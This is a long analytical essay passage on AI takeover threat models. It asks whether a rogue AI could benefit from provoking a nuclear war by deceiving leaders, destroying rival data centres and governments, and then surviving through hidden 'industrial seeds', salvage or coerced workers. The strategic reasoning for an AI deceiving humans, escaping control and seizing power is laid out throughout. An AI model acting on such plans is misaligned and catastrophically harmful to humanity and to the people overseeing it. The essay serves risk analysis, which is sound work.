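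These plans have gaps. As far as is publicly known, only the American president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib point out that if the president died in an attack, the country might be less able to use them until it was clear who had taken over. They expect governments that feared such an attack to give more people the authority to launch, or to set up "dead hand" systems that would launch automatically. Either change would help a state retaliate after losing its leaders, but would also make accidental war more likely.

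If central governments did fall, how much the AI gained would depend mostly on whether the survivors fought each other, joined the AI or united against it.

Clymer compares the United States and China with the peoples whom the Spanish conquistadors turned against each other before conquering them. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, had already used the same history in a blog post to argue that a small AI could take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He found allies who resented Aztec rule, and by the final assault on the capital in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, when it was suffering from a civil war and a plague.

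Kokotajlo, who warns that he is not a historian, attributes these victories to somewhat better technology and greater skill in strategy and diplomacy. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, from a history textbook, lists factors that historians emphasise, including firearms and horses, the commanders' boldness, and divisions within the two empires.

Readers of the blog post objected that it said too little about disease. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and that it struck Cortés's allies as well. He suspected that disease helped the Spanish mainly by causing chaos they could exploit. If he is right, the comparison fits a preparatory war quite well, because a nuclear war would cause chaos too.

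His third example supports the case for war less. Afonso de Albuquerque seized a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. So a small force could win without a prior disaster, although Afonso wanted only ports, not whole empires.

There are other reasons to be careful with the analogy. Cortés's allies already hated the Aztecs and expected to gain by joining him. An AI would have to find people who expected to gain by helping it, perhaps after they had learned that it had started a nuclear war. The Spanish also wanted to rule the people they conquered, not exterminate them, yet they still took about forty years to secure complete control of Peru. In that time Manco Inca, a ruler they had installed, led a rebellion that wiped out four columns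 of Spanish reinforcements.

However, a state can keep fighting after heavy losses, as Iran did in 2026. In February, the United States and Israel attacked its armed forces and senior leaders. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks and Israel hit thousands more, according to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026). Iran went on firing hidden missiles and drones at its enemies. On 1 March its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, the Modern War Institute at West Point reports.

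Iran could still hit distant targets after the attack on its leaders. RUSI, a British defence institute, cannot tell whether the surviving leaders ordered the strikes on Amazon or a more junior commander acted independently. An AI could not assume that killing a country's leaders would end organised resistance, especially if local commanders already had weapons and general orders.

The comparison is limited because Iran suffered conventional bombing. A countervalue nuclear attack could kill a large part of the population in a day and destroy the food distribution, hospitals and transport that a government needs to keep an army together. But a counterforce attack on a large country might leave many more towns functioning and officials alive, at least until the harvest failed.

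Fighting between states could also continue after the nuclear exchange. There might be nobody with the authority to agree to a ceasefire, and the survivors would have strong reasons for revenge. This would help the AI by using up the remaining weapons, but it would also keep people armed and organised, and their patrols and scouts might find the AI's bases while looking for the enemy's.

The bitterness left by a nuclear war might help the AI more than the physical damage. Players in all four of RAND's exercises thought the United States would need to work with China against a rogue AI, and they wanted a private channel set up in advance for doing so. The two countries would find it much harder to sign a treaty like the one in Clymer's story if each had just destroyed the other's cities. The best argument for the second premise may therefore be that a nuclear war would stop states from cooperating,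 even where it left them able to fight.

### Rival AI projects

The war would also have to disable rival AI projects, which could stop the AI without help from an army. In Clymer's story, the AI takes over some of its rivals' data centres but leaves others alone because the AIs inside defend them too well. A missile could destroy a data centre that was too secure to hack.

Most of the large targets are in the United States. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. Texas has 15 of them, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. The largest is in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the Modern War Institute, two-thirds of new American data centres are going to rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* describes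 many new, very large sites in places such as Abilene and El Paso in Texas and South Bend in Indiana.

Because of this shift, an attack on big cities would miss many of the most important computers. The explosions could still cut off their electricity, staff and spare parts. An attack on missile silos might also affect some of them, since Nebraska and Montana both have silo fields, and a developer plans a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana. The Intercept (2026) compares the spread of data centres to the Cold War decision to put silos in thinly populated parts of the Upper Midwest, because data centres may also make their neighbours a target.

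Using one warhead on each of Epoch AI's 99 sites would take about 2.5 per cent of the world's deployed warheads, so numbers would not be much of an obstacle. Nuclear target lists are secret, but the Iranian strikes make it more plausible that planners have at least thought about including data centres. According to RUSI, those strikes were the first physical attacks on the public cloud, and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that they disrupted banking and payments. The Modern War Institute thinks Russia may come to see AI data centres as important strategic targets. A nuclear war would also remove a protection that American and Chinese data centres have now. Most are on home territory, which the institute says only a very aggressive enemy would attack.

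Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the fear of falling permanently behind already gives states a reason to disable each other's most advanced AI projects. They write that nobody can currently defend data centres above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But they think governments could usually rely on sabotage and cyberattacks instead of missiles. They also advise companies to build far from cities so that an attack would endanger few people. If companies did that, a war over AI could wreck the leading projects, removing the AI's rivals, while leaving most people alive and humanity not much weaker.

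Even a thorough attack on the known sites would miss many computers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and estimated that they held 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The rest was elsewhere, and there are over ten thousand data centres of all kinds worldwide. Cloud companies already design their services to survive the loss of a building. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centres outside the region.

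Copies of a rival AI would be even harder to eliminate. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and its owner can keep copies in several countries. If the developer has published the weights, other people may have copies too. A copy needs chips and power to run, and a surviving data centre in Finland or Malaysia might have enough of both.

A nuclear war would probably do more to prevent new rival AIs than to destroy existing ones. Training a much stronger model takes huge numbers of chips in one place, a steady supply of electricity and a working chip industry, and a war could deprive everyone of these for years. That would help an AI like the one Clymer describes, although the same losses could halt its own progress.

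The war could also help one rival by destroying the others. An exchange between the United States and Russia that spared China would ruin most of the world's largest data centres and leave Chinese projects in the lead. Surviving governments might then give these projects whatever they asked for, particularly if they suspected that another AI was behind the war. An AI planning such a war would therefore need to consider which countries would fight.

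### Who would control the war

An AI that provoked a nuclear war would have little control over what the war destroyed, because people would still decide how to fight it. Singer, who writes on military technology, argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that leaders would not follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. He is responding partly to a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, and he thinks such results are a poor guide to real wars.

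As evidence, Singer cites an American law for the 2025 budget year that calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch. In China that authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Singer admits that governments can change or ignore laws, and he puts more weight on politics. He argues that leaders who reach the top are usually confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives.

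This is a good argument against a Skynet-style war, but it has much less force against a preparatory war, because a leader can keep sole control of the weapons and still be deceived into using them. Singer himself reports that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. He concludes that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, partly because new missiles could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also think the combination of AI and nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than swarms of armed drones are, and they describe six ways it could make escalation more likely.

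Fooling a leader is far from enough to cause a nuclear war. The leaders in the incidents Singer mentions reacted to fake images or shared them online, but none fired a nuclear weapon as a result. Officials would have strong reasons to check evidence that pointed towards nuclear war. An AI might get several chances, but a failed attempt could reveal it while every army was still intact.

Even if the AI deceived a government into launching, it would gain much less than it would from launch authority, because it could not choose targets to suit its own plan. Military planners would have chosen them with human enemies in mind. They would have good reason to give priority to silos, ports and command posts, but no particular reason to destroy the one data centre that worried the AI most or to spare the region where it had hidden its factories.

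The AI could not set the size of the war either. Clymer's AI gets only a conventional war, and he explains that "even AI superintelligence cannot dictate the course of history". A nuclear war could stop after a few explosions, leaving nearly all the world's forces undamaged and on alert. It could also spread to countries that the AI had counted on to stay out. If states had set up the automatic launch systems that Goldstein and Salib fear, some escalation might happen before anyone, including the AI, could react.

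The timing would be uncertain for the same reason. Leaders might delay for months while rival AIs improved, or a crisis might escalate into war before the AI had finished its preparations. The AI could not postpone the war once missiles had been launched.

An AI could allow for all this by preparing for several different wars, as Clymer's AI does to some extent. But a plan that works after almost any kind of war might also work without one. The AI would then have to decide whether the extra advantage from a war was worth the risk of starting one it could not control.

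## Whether the AI could keep running and rebuild after the war

Whether an AI would lose less than governments in a nuclear war depends on how long it could keep running without the people who now supply its electricity, cooling and spare parts, and on whether it could ever replace what it lost.

### Storage, salvage and manufacture

An AI is self-sufficient if it can power, repair and replace its own hardware without human workers. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, proposed a strict definition. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She thinks AIs would have to reach this point before killing the last person, or they would die out too.

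An AI could fail that test and still last for some time. There are three levels:

- With stored supplies, the AI runs on the fuel, batteries and spare parts it had before the war. These might last for days or months.
- With salvage, it collects chips, solar panels and motors from the ruins and uses them for repairs. This could keep it going for years, perhaps decades, but the stock of usable parts would shrink.
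- With manufacture, it makes new chips and machines from raw materials, and can in principle continue for as long as the materials last.

Only manufacturing passes Cotra's test. An AI might be able to kill scattered survivors using only salvage, if it could finish before the salvage ran out. But most arguments that an AI would want everyone dead assume it has plans for the distant future, and it would eventually need manufacturing to carry them out.

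Cotra compares repair to the way a living body holds off decay. Growth is harder than repair, though at first the AIs could fit more copies of themselves onto the chips they had by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings and power supplies to run them.

### Heninger's argument that killing everyone is suicide

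Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like ours would probably doom itself. He was answering Yudkowsky's remark that losing to a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger accepts that people could lose this way but denies that the AI would have won, because both sides can lose a conflict.

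His reasoning starts with the power grid. Data centres need electricity from power stations that people run, and many parts of the system break and need replacements that people make. The chips themselves last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies at each step and the steps spread around the world. Much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

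Heninger considers four objections. The AI might work out how to do everything itself, but he replies that it could not be confident of this without trying, and would be risking its future on untested skills. Robot hands as good as ours would not be enough, since nearly everyone has such hands and few people can run a chip factory. If the AI tried to practise beforehand, people would be far more likely to notice it making semiconductors than lying about its goals. It might instead enslave skilled workers, or persuade them to help, until it had learned their jobs, but there are many of them in many countries, and it would need all the relevant ones to cooperate.

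The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger answers that the usual argument for expecting an AI to kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, which would give it a reason to survive. An AI without such goals would also have less reason to seek power. He admits that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

One reader complained that Heninger had missed obvious partial remedies because he had not tried to consider these problems from the perspective of an AI that wanted to solve them. Heninger's point about practice does seem weaker than his others. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can do the work. An AI could then practise openly, on its owners' instructions and with their money.

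Heninger was writing about everyone dying suddenly. A preparatory war would leave many people alive, including some electricians and chip engineers, so the AI would not lose all human skill at once. But the war would also wreck machinery that sudden extinction would leave standing. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin objects to Skynet's early war in the third *Terminator* film for this reason. Skynet controls only a few drones, and the war would destroy most of the chip production it needs to make more. The objection applies to any AI that goes to war before it has machines of its own in safe places.

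### Power, chips and satellites after a nuclear war

Explosions near the ground would destroy power stations, power lines and substations. An explosion high in the atmosphere would not destroy them directly, but would send out an electromagnetic pulse over a wide area. In CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, two American officers call it a myth that such a pulse would disable everything electronic. Long cables and railway tracks collect a lot of energy from the pulse, while small devices collect little. One device may fail while an identical one a few metres away survives. Some equipment would only need a restart, but a working phone or computer might still be useless without a network or power. The officers quote a congressional commission's 2008 warning that a single attack might shut down a large part of the American grid, and that many people might eventually die as a result.

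Specialists disagree about how badly an electromagnetic pulse would damage the grid. After a three-year study, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities support, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could damage electronics on the transmission system and cause the voltage to collapse across a region. It found no support for warnings of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. EPRI also expected minimal damage to large transformers, according to Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019). This matters because large transformers are slow to replace. Participants in the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force rejected the study. Their *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute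 (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that the grid would remain unprotected if the government relied on EPRI's methods and conclusions.

Even if EPRI was right, we can infer little about a general war from its result. The study covered only a single explosion and only the transmission system, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*. EPRI's own expert, Randy Horton, did not want people to think the institute had solved the whole problem. A pulse "would hit everything", he says in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. A large nuclear war could produce several pulses and destroy power stations directly, and it would kill or scatter the crews who would otherwise restore power. Much of the grid in the countries that took part would probably be down for months at least.

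Large data centres would be hard to run without the grid. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks use an average of about 160 megawatts each for computing equipment. The panels on a house roof produce about one kilowatt, averaged over the year, so one such site would need the panels from roughly 160,000 houses, as well as batteries. Data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel to run them for days. An AI that needed a whole site to run would stop soon after the grid failed, unless the site had its own power station and a supply of fuel.

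New chips would be even harder to get. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could manage on its own. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. A nuclear war could destroy the machines as well, especially if it began over Taiwan, as the fighting does in Clymer's story. Even factories that weren't hit would stop without steady power, pure chemicals and spare parts from abroad.

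The war might also cut the AI's sites off from one another by disabling satellites. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) modelled how a single explosion in space would affect the more than 13,000 satellites in low orbits. In the model, the initial burst disabled only 2.9 per cent of them. But the explosion filled part of the Earth's magnetic field with electrons, which damaged the other satellites each time they passed through, and about 98 per cent had failed within a week. Tripling the satellites' assumed radiation tolerance delayed most failures by only days. Disabled satellites cannot steer, so the team expects about 19 collisions in the first year instead of one. Replacements could face radiation and debris for years.

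Petersen and colleagues chose a case with an especially strong effect. Some explosions would leave no lasting belt of electrons, and a war fought entirely on the ground might spare the satellites. Losing the satellites would probably hurt the AI less than it would hurt armed forces, which use them for communication, reconnaissance and missile warning. Copies of an AI with the same goals could carry on separately until they regained contact.

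### Shulman's industrial seed

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman describes how an AI might survive such a war and rebuild. He imagines some remote, isolated facilities with enough equipment to build tools that build more tools. Each would be an industrial seed, a small stock of machines from which an industry could regrow. It would not need to be as efficient as today's specialised supply chains, but only to "produce more parts than it loses to decay".

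Shulman thinks the threat of mutual destruction might do little to deter an AI with a seed, meaning a few copies with the means to rebuild. Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so he reasons that goals which survive this process are unlikely to include much concern for any one copy. Such an AI could accept the loss of nearly all its copies and hardware as long as a seed survived. Patel compares the copies to worker ants that die to protect their queen. The AI could then start a nuclear war or release biological weapons and destroy as much as possible of the industry outside its seeds.

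The claim about training is a guess about the psychology of systems that nobody has built yet, but Shulman's conclusion could hold without it. An AI that cared a lot about its existing hardware might still risk a war if it expected to get back more than it lost. A more serious problem is that governments that found the seed could deter the AI again by threatening to destroy the one thing it had to keep. The AI would therefore have to hide its factories or have several of them. Shulman also limits his argument to AIs that act together. If several AIs were competing, two that fought a ruinous war would both fall behind the ones that stayed out.

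He calls the seed "a very extreme technological demand". With current technology, the seed would have to be very large, mainly because chip factories depend on so many suppliers. Otherwise, the AI would first have to invent more compact equipment, perhaps a much more capable version of the 3D printer.

Yudkowsky expects the AI to have less difficulty. In a passage discussed in *one does not simply replace the humans*, he writes that a sufficiently powerful AI could readily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". He is thinking of self-copying microscopic machines, which Turchin's scenario does not rely on. Cotra is also unwilling to give this possibility a very low probability. Such machines would free the AI from chip factories, but they would also make it so powerful that it would hardly need a war first.

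### When a seed grows and when it wears out

A simple model makes Shulman's condition precise. Let K0 be the number of machines the AI has when the war ends. Let g be the yearly rate at which machines make new machines, and d the yearly rate at which they wear out. If both rates stay constant, the number of machines after t years is

K(t) = K0·e^((g−d)t)

The stock of robots grows if g is larger than d and shrinks if g is smaller. Suppose the AI starts with 1,000 robots and d is 0.2, which means a robot works for five years on average. If g is 0.5, the stock grows at a net rate of 0.3 and doubles every 2.3 years (ln 2 / 0.3). It reaches a million robots in about 23 years. If g is only 0.15, the stock halves about every 14 years.

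| g | d | Stock doubles or halves | Robots after 10 years | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.2 | Doubles every year | About 1 million | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Doubles every 2.3 years | About 20,000 | 23 years |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Doubles every 6.9 years | About 2,700 | 69 years |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | Halves every 14 years | About 610 | Never |
| 0 | 0.2 | Halves every 3.5 years | About 135 | Never |

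A million is a useful target because Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies. Even in the fairly favourable case of 23 years, the war's survivors would have about a generation to recover and look for the AI.

The highest growth rate in the table is from Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a senior researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, used government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to work out how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and most of the output went into building more machines. He estimated that it could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Doubling every year requires g to exceed d by 0.69. Binder assumed no new technology and thinks the true rate would probably be higher.

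Binder's calculation is a guide to g only if industry is intact, because it assumes that every industry can supply the others. A war would leave some industries in ruins and others untouched, and a steelworks cannot use its full capacity if the power station that supplies it has been destroyed. He estimates that even an undamaged economy would start slowly. If AI that could do all human work had arrived in 2026, electricity generation would have taken about four years to double, because power stations need so much capital, and robot production would have started from almost nothing.

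The model's assumption of a constant g is therefore unrealistic after a war. A thousand robots could not staff mines, refineries and chip factories at the same time. They might produce almost nothing new for years, then grow quickly once they had a working set of factories. The model also treats all machines as alike. If the robots could build new bodies but no new chips, the supply of chips would limit growth. With Heninger's chip lifetime of five to seven years and no replacements, half of the AI's chips would be gone in roughly three and a half to five years.

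An AI whose machines wore out faster than it replaced them would eventually run out of them, but a large initial stock would give it time. With g at 0.15 and d at 0.2, a million robots would take about 138 years to fall to 1,000. The AI could use those years to improve its factories until g was higher than d. If it started with 1,000 robots, it would have far less room for mistakes. The war would also lower g and raise d, since it would destroy suppliers, expose equipment to fire and weather, and fill the sky with smoke that would reduce the output of solar panels.

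### The dispute over salvage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could start rebuilding with very little. He imagines that everyone on Earth has dropped dead, leaving one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. The AI can run another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and the work goes faster as they build more robots from scrap.

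Byrnes points out that solar panels can work for 30 years and says chips can last for decades, particularly if kept cool and free of dust. Many houses contain a decent chip, and he thinks the big data centres hold hundreds of millions more. Students have built crude robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. He agrees that the AIs would take a long time to get a chip industry running, but thinks they would have as long as they needed.

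One of Byrnes's critics argued that the power stations would fail within days or weeks, and that everything else would then stop. Unless AIs had already automated the economy, the critic expected them to need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. Byrnes answered that the AI in his scenario had a solar panel so that it would not need the grid. The critic had overlooked this, and conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

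Another critic raised a problem that solar power wouldn't solve. A robot made from old car parts would be less precise and reliable than the robot that built it, and the work would wear out the original. Each generation might be worse at making the next, so g would fall over time. The robots and panels might wear out long before the robots could make a chip. Byrnes replied that existing supply chains are complicated because companies designed them to be cheap, and that an AI could choose simpler methods. For example, it could etch chips with electron beams, which would be very slow but would need much simpler machines than the most advanced factories use.

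The dispute depends heavily on how much computing power an AI needs. Byrnes assumes that about one chip could run a mind as capable as a human's. He acknowledges that if each robot took thousands of high-quality chips to control, the AI might run out of salvaged chips before it could make its own. It is also uncertain how long chips last. If they last 30 years instead of six, d for chips falls from about 0.17 to 0.03, and half of them would still work after about 20 years.

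Byrnes seems to be right that losing the grid would not by itself stop a sufficiently efficient AI. But his example is an empty world with nearly everything left intact. After a preparatory war, fire and blast would have destroyed some of the best salvage, and hundreds of millions of survivors might be looking for the same panels, batteries and tools. They would also have good reason to smash or dismantle an unfamiliar robot, so two robots would be unlikely to last long. Turchin notes that the chances improve with 10 or 1,000 robots, and that a single factory might have 1,000. An AI that planned the war could also have put robots and spare chips somewhere remote beforehand, so that it could start rebuilding from its own small stock and depend less on salvage.

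### Human workers as a substitute

People could do much of the work that robots could not. In the first part of his interview with Patel, Shulman describes workers who wear a smartphone on a headset. The AI sees and hears what they do and tells them how to move. They need no training, because the AI would do the looking and deciding that take up much of people's time even in an advanced factory. Shulman had in mind a growing economy in which such workers would be very well paid, but after a nuclear war, an AI with a store of food could offer much worse terms.

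The AI would need many people to keep running. Cotra guesses that it would take tens of millions of humans to sustain the AIs of 2026, and Lee agrees. Cotra asks whether an AI with millions of robots might need only a few thousand people for the awkward jobs. Lee doubts it, because those jobs are scattered across the world. If the AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Workers also have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables.

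If 800 million people survived the war and the famine after it, tens of millions of workers would be only a few per cent of them. Finding the right people would be harder. The AI would have to bring them together with working machines, feed them, and move materials between continents with most ports and fuel supplies gone. Many would have lost their families and might suspect that the AI had caused the war. They would have a reason and an opportunity to sabotage the machines. Lee thinks a society in which AI gives all the orders through earpieces could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he expects, or at least hopes, that people would not tolerate it.

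The AI could attack survivors elsewhere, but it could not kill its own workers until robots had taken over their jobs, so coercion would delay the end of the second stage. Coercion would be most useful to an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, and such an AI would already be close to self-sufficiency. Cotra considers small groups of coerced workers or willing defectors a serious concern in that case.

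### Robots and factories in 2026

No AI had come close to self-sufficiency by late 2026. Cotra estimated that manufacturers were producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but said they were not very useful yet. Price was becoming less of an obstacle. In August, Binder wrote that the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla was reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Robots trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder wrote that the factories and machines needed to automate production "do not yet exist".

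Researchers disagree about whether robots are limited more by their bodies or by their software. Cotra leans towards software, and Binder is confident that it is software. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so a machine with a skilled controller can already do skilled work. Lee thinks robot bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. He worries that a robot might have to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

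Lee's concern about repairs bears on the growth condition. A wear rate, d, of 0.2 means that robots last five years. If they were beyond repair after only a few months, d would be several times larger than any growth rate Binder's figures could support. An AI could reduce d by repairing its robots instead of replacing them, but the repairs would take other robots' labour.

Factory automation was further along than general-purpose robots, but factories still needed people. Cotra describes almost fully automated factories in which somebody still picks things up and puts them down. Lee expects companies to automate between 95 and 99 per cent of many jobs and keep a person for the rest, because this will be cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But if an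 AI had killed or lost its workers, having nobody to do that one task could stop production altogether.

Cotra makes a similar point about farming in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Modern machines have greatly increased harvests, but output would fall to zero if every farm worker disappeared. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce anything at all in an industry without people. Later in 2026, she thought AI was very close to this point in AI research but probably not there yet. Running the whole chain from mines and power stations to finished chips would come later. Even adequacy would not be enough for an industrial seed, because a factory that produced a few chips a year could still lose more chips than it made.

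Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. Both are forecasting for an AI that still has working power stations and factories when the people are gone. An AI that started a nuclear war would need to be self-sufficient with whatever the war left, which would probably take longer to achieve.

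## Starvation after the war and who would survive it

An AI would not need working robots to cause most of the deaths that might follow a large nuclear war. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many. Most of these later victims would starve, many in countries that no missile had hit.

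### From burning cities to failed harvests

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report requested by Congress, describes how fires from a nuclear war could put soot into the stratosphere. A nuclear explosion can ignite flammable material for kilometres around. If a city contains enough fuel and the weather is right, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air can lift soot into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has no rain, so soot there can stay for years and spread around the world.

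The soot blocks sunlight, so land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Staple crops need a certain amount of warmth to ripen, so in northern farming regions they might grow all summer and yield almost nothing. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) puts the lowest temperatures two to three years after the war.

Poor harvests in a few exporting countries then cause shortages nearly everywhere. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply about 60 per cent of the calories people eat. It assumes 37 million tonnes of soot, about what a major war between India and Pakistan might produce. In the model, most countries lose at least half of their imports, mainly because the cold severely reduces harvests in the biggest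 exporting countries. The model cuts each country's exports only in proportion to its harvest, but frightened governments might ban exports altogether, as several did in the much smaller rice crisis of 2007–2008.

### How many people might starve

Much of the recent work on famine builds on a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues. They used a climate model to simulate the weather that would follow six different amounts of soot. From this they estimated harvests of the four main staples and catches of sea fish, then calculated how many people each country could feed once its stores were gone. They assumed that international food trade would stop.

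| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used on urban targets | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last row shows a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, and the other rows show wars between India and Pakistan. Xia's team used the 2010 world population, so 5.3 billion was nearly four in five people.

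The largest war in the table is close to the worst case. It involves about 400 more warheads than all nuclear states combined have deployed, and all of them hit urban areas. The National Academies committee thinks states would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals, and the largest of its four scenarios has 2,000 warheads. The committee wants future studies to include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities.

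The committee ran no models and gave no death toll. It mainly showed how uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next, with the widest gaps in knowledge at the first step, fires, and the last, human behaviour. It called for several groups to model the same wars so that others could compare the results. A United Nations panel is working on its own assessment, due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

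Yuning Shi and colleagues have since tested the crop estimates by simulating maize at 38,572 locations. Production fell by 7 per cent in the smallest war and 80 per cent in the largest, ScienceAlert reports. Xia's team had found losses of 7 and about 90 per cent for the main staples. The agreement supports the crop modelling more than the climate modelling, because many studies in this field reuse the same climate simulations. Jehn also points out that nobody has yet calibrated crop models for such dim light.

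Specialists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. According to Jehn, estimates of how well modern cities would burn range from too little for a nuclear winter to enough to guarantee one. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated milder effects than the group around Alan Robock, which includes Xia, and accused that group of making pessimistic assumptions. Outsiders cannot easily check the Los Alamos work because its data and code are hard to obtain. Boyd and Wilson, who study island refuges, mention a middle estimate of 30 million tonnes of soot for an American-Russian war, with a likely range of 14 to 66 million. The National Academies committee found poor data on how much burnable material cities contain, and large uncertainty about how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove.

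### Foods that need little sunlight

The biggest change in the research since 2022 concerns what people might do about the cold. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (2024), Rivers, Hinge and colleagues calculated how much of its people's minimum calorie needs each country could meet in the 150-million-tonne case, month by month for ten years. With no trade and no adaptation, the world as a whole could meet 15 per cent. Wasting less, and eating crops that now go to animals and biofuel plants, raised this to 29 per cent. If governments also kept stored food for the coldest years and always put people before livestock, it reached 51 per cent.

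They then added what they call resilient foods, which depend less on the present climate. Some are fairly simple, such as seaweed, greenhouse vegetables and crops that tolerate cold. Others need factories, such as sugar made from wood and edible bacteria grown on natural gas. These brought the total to 68 per cent of the world's food needs without trade. With trade and every adaptation, the total could reach 109 per cent, and nobody would have to starve.

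Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, goes further and supposes that every crop on Earth dies at once and none can be grown again. Even in September, when American food stocks are lowest, they could feed the whole country for 21 to 22 months if people ate 2,100 calories a day and animals got none of the grain. He thinks the United States could probably build enough factories in that time to grow gas-fed bacteria for food, though with little margin for error. The factories would cost about $530 billion and use 16 per cent of the country's natural gas. The bacteria would not provide a complete diet, but *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examined combinations of resilient foods and found that adequate diets appear technically achievable.

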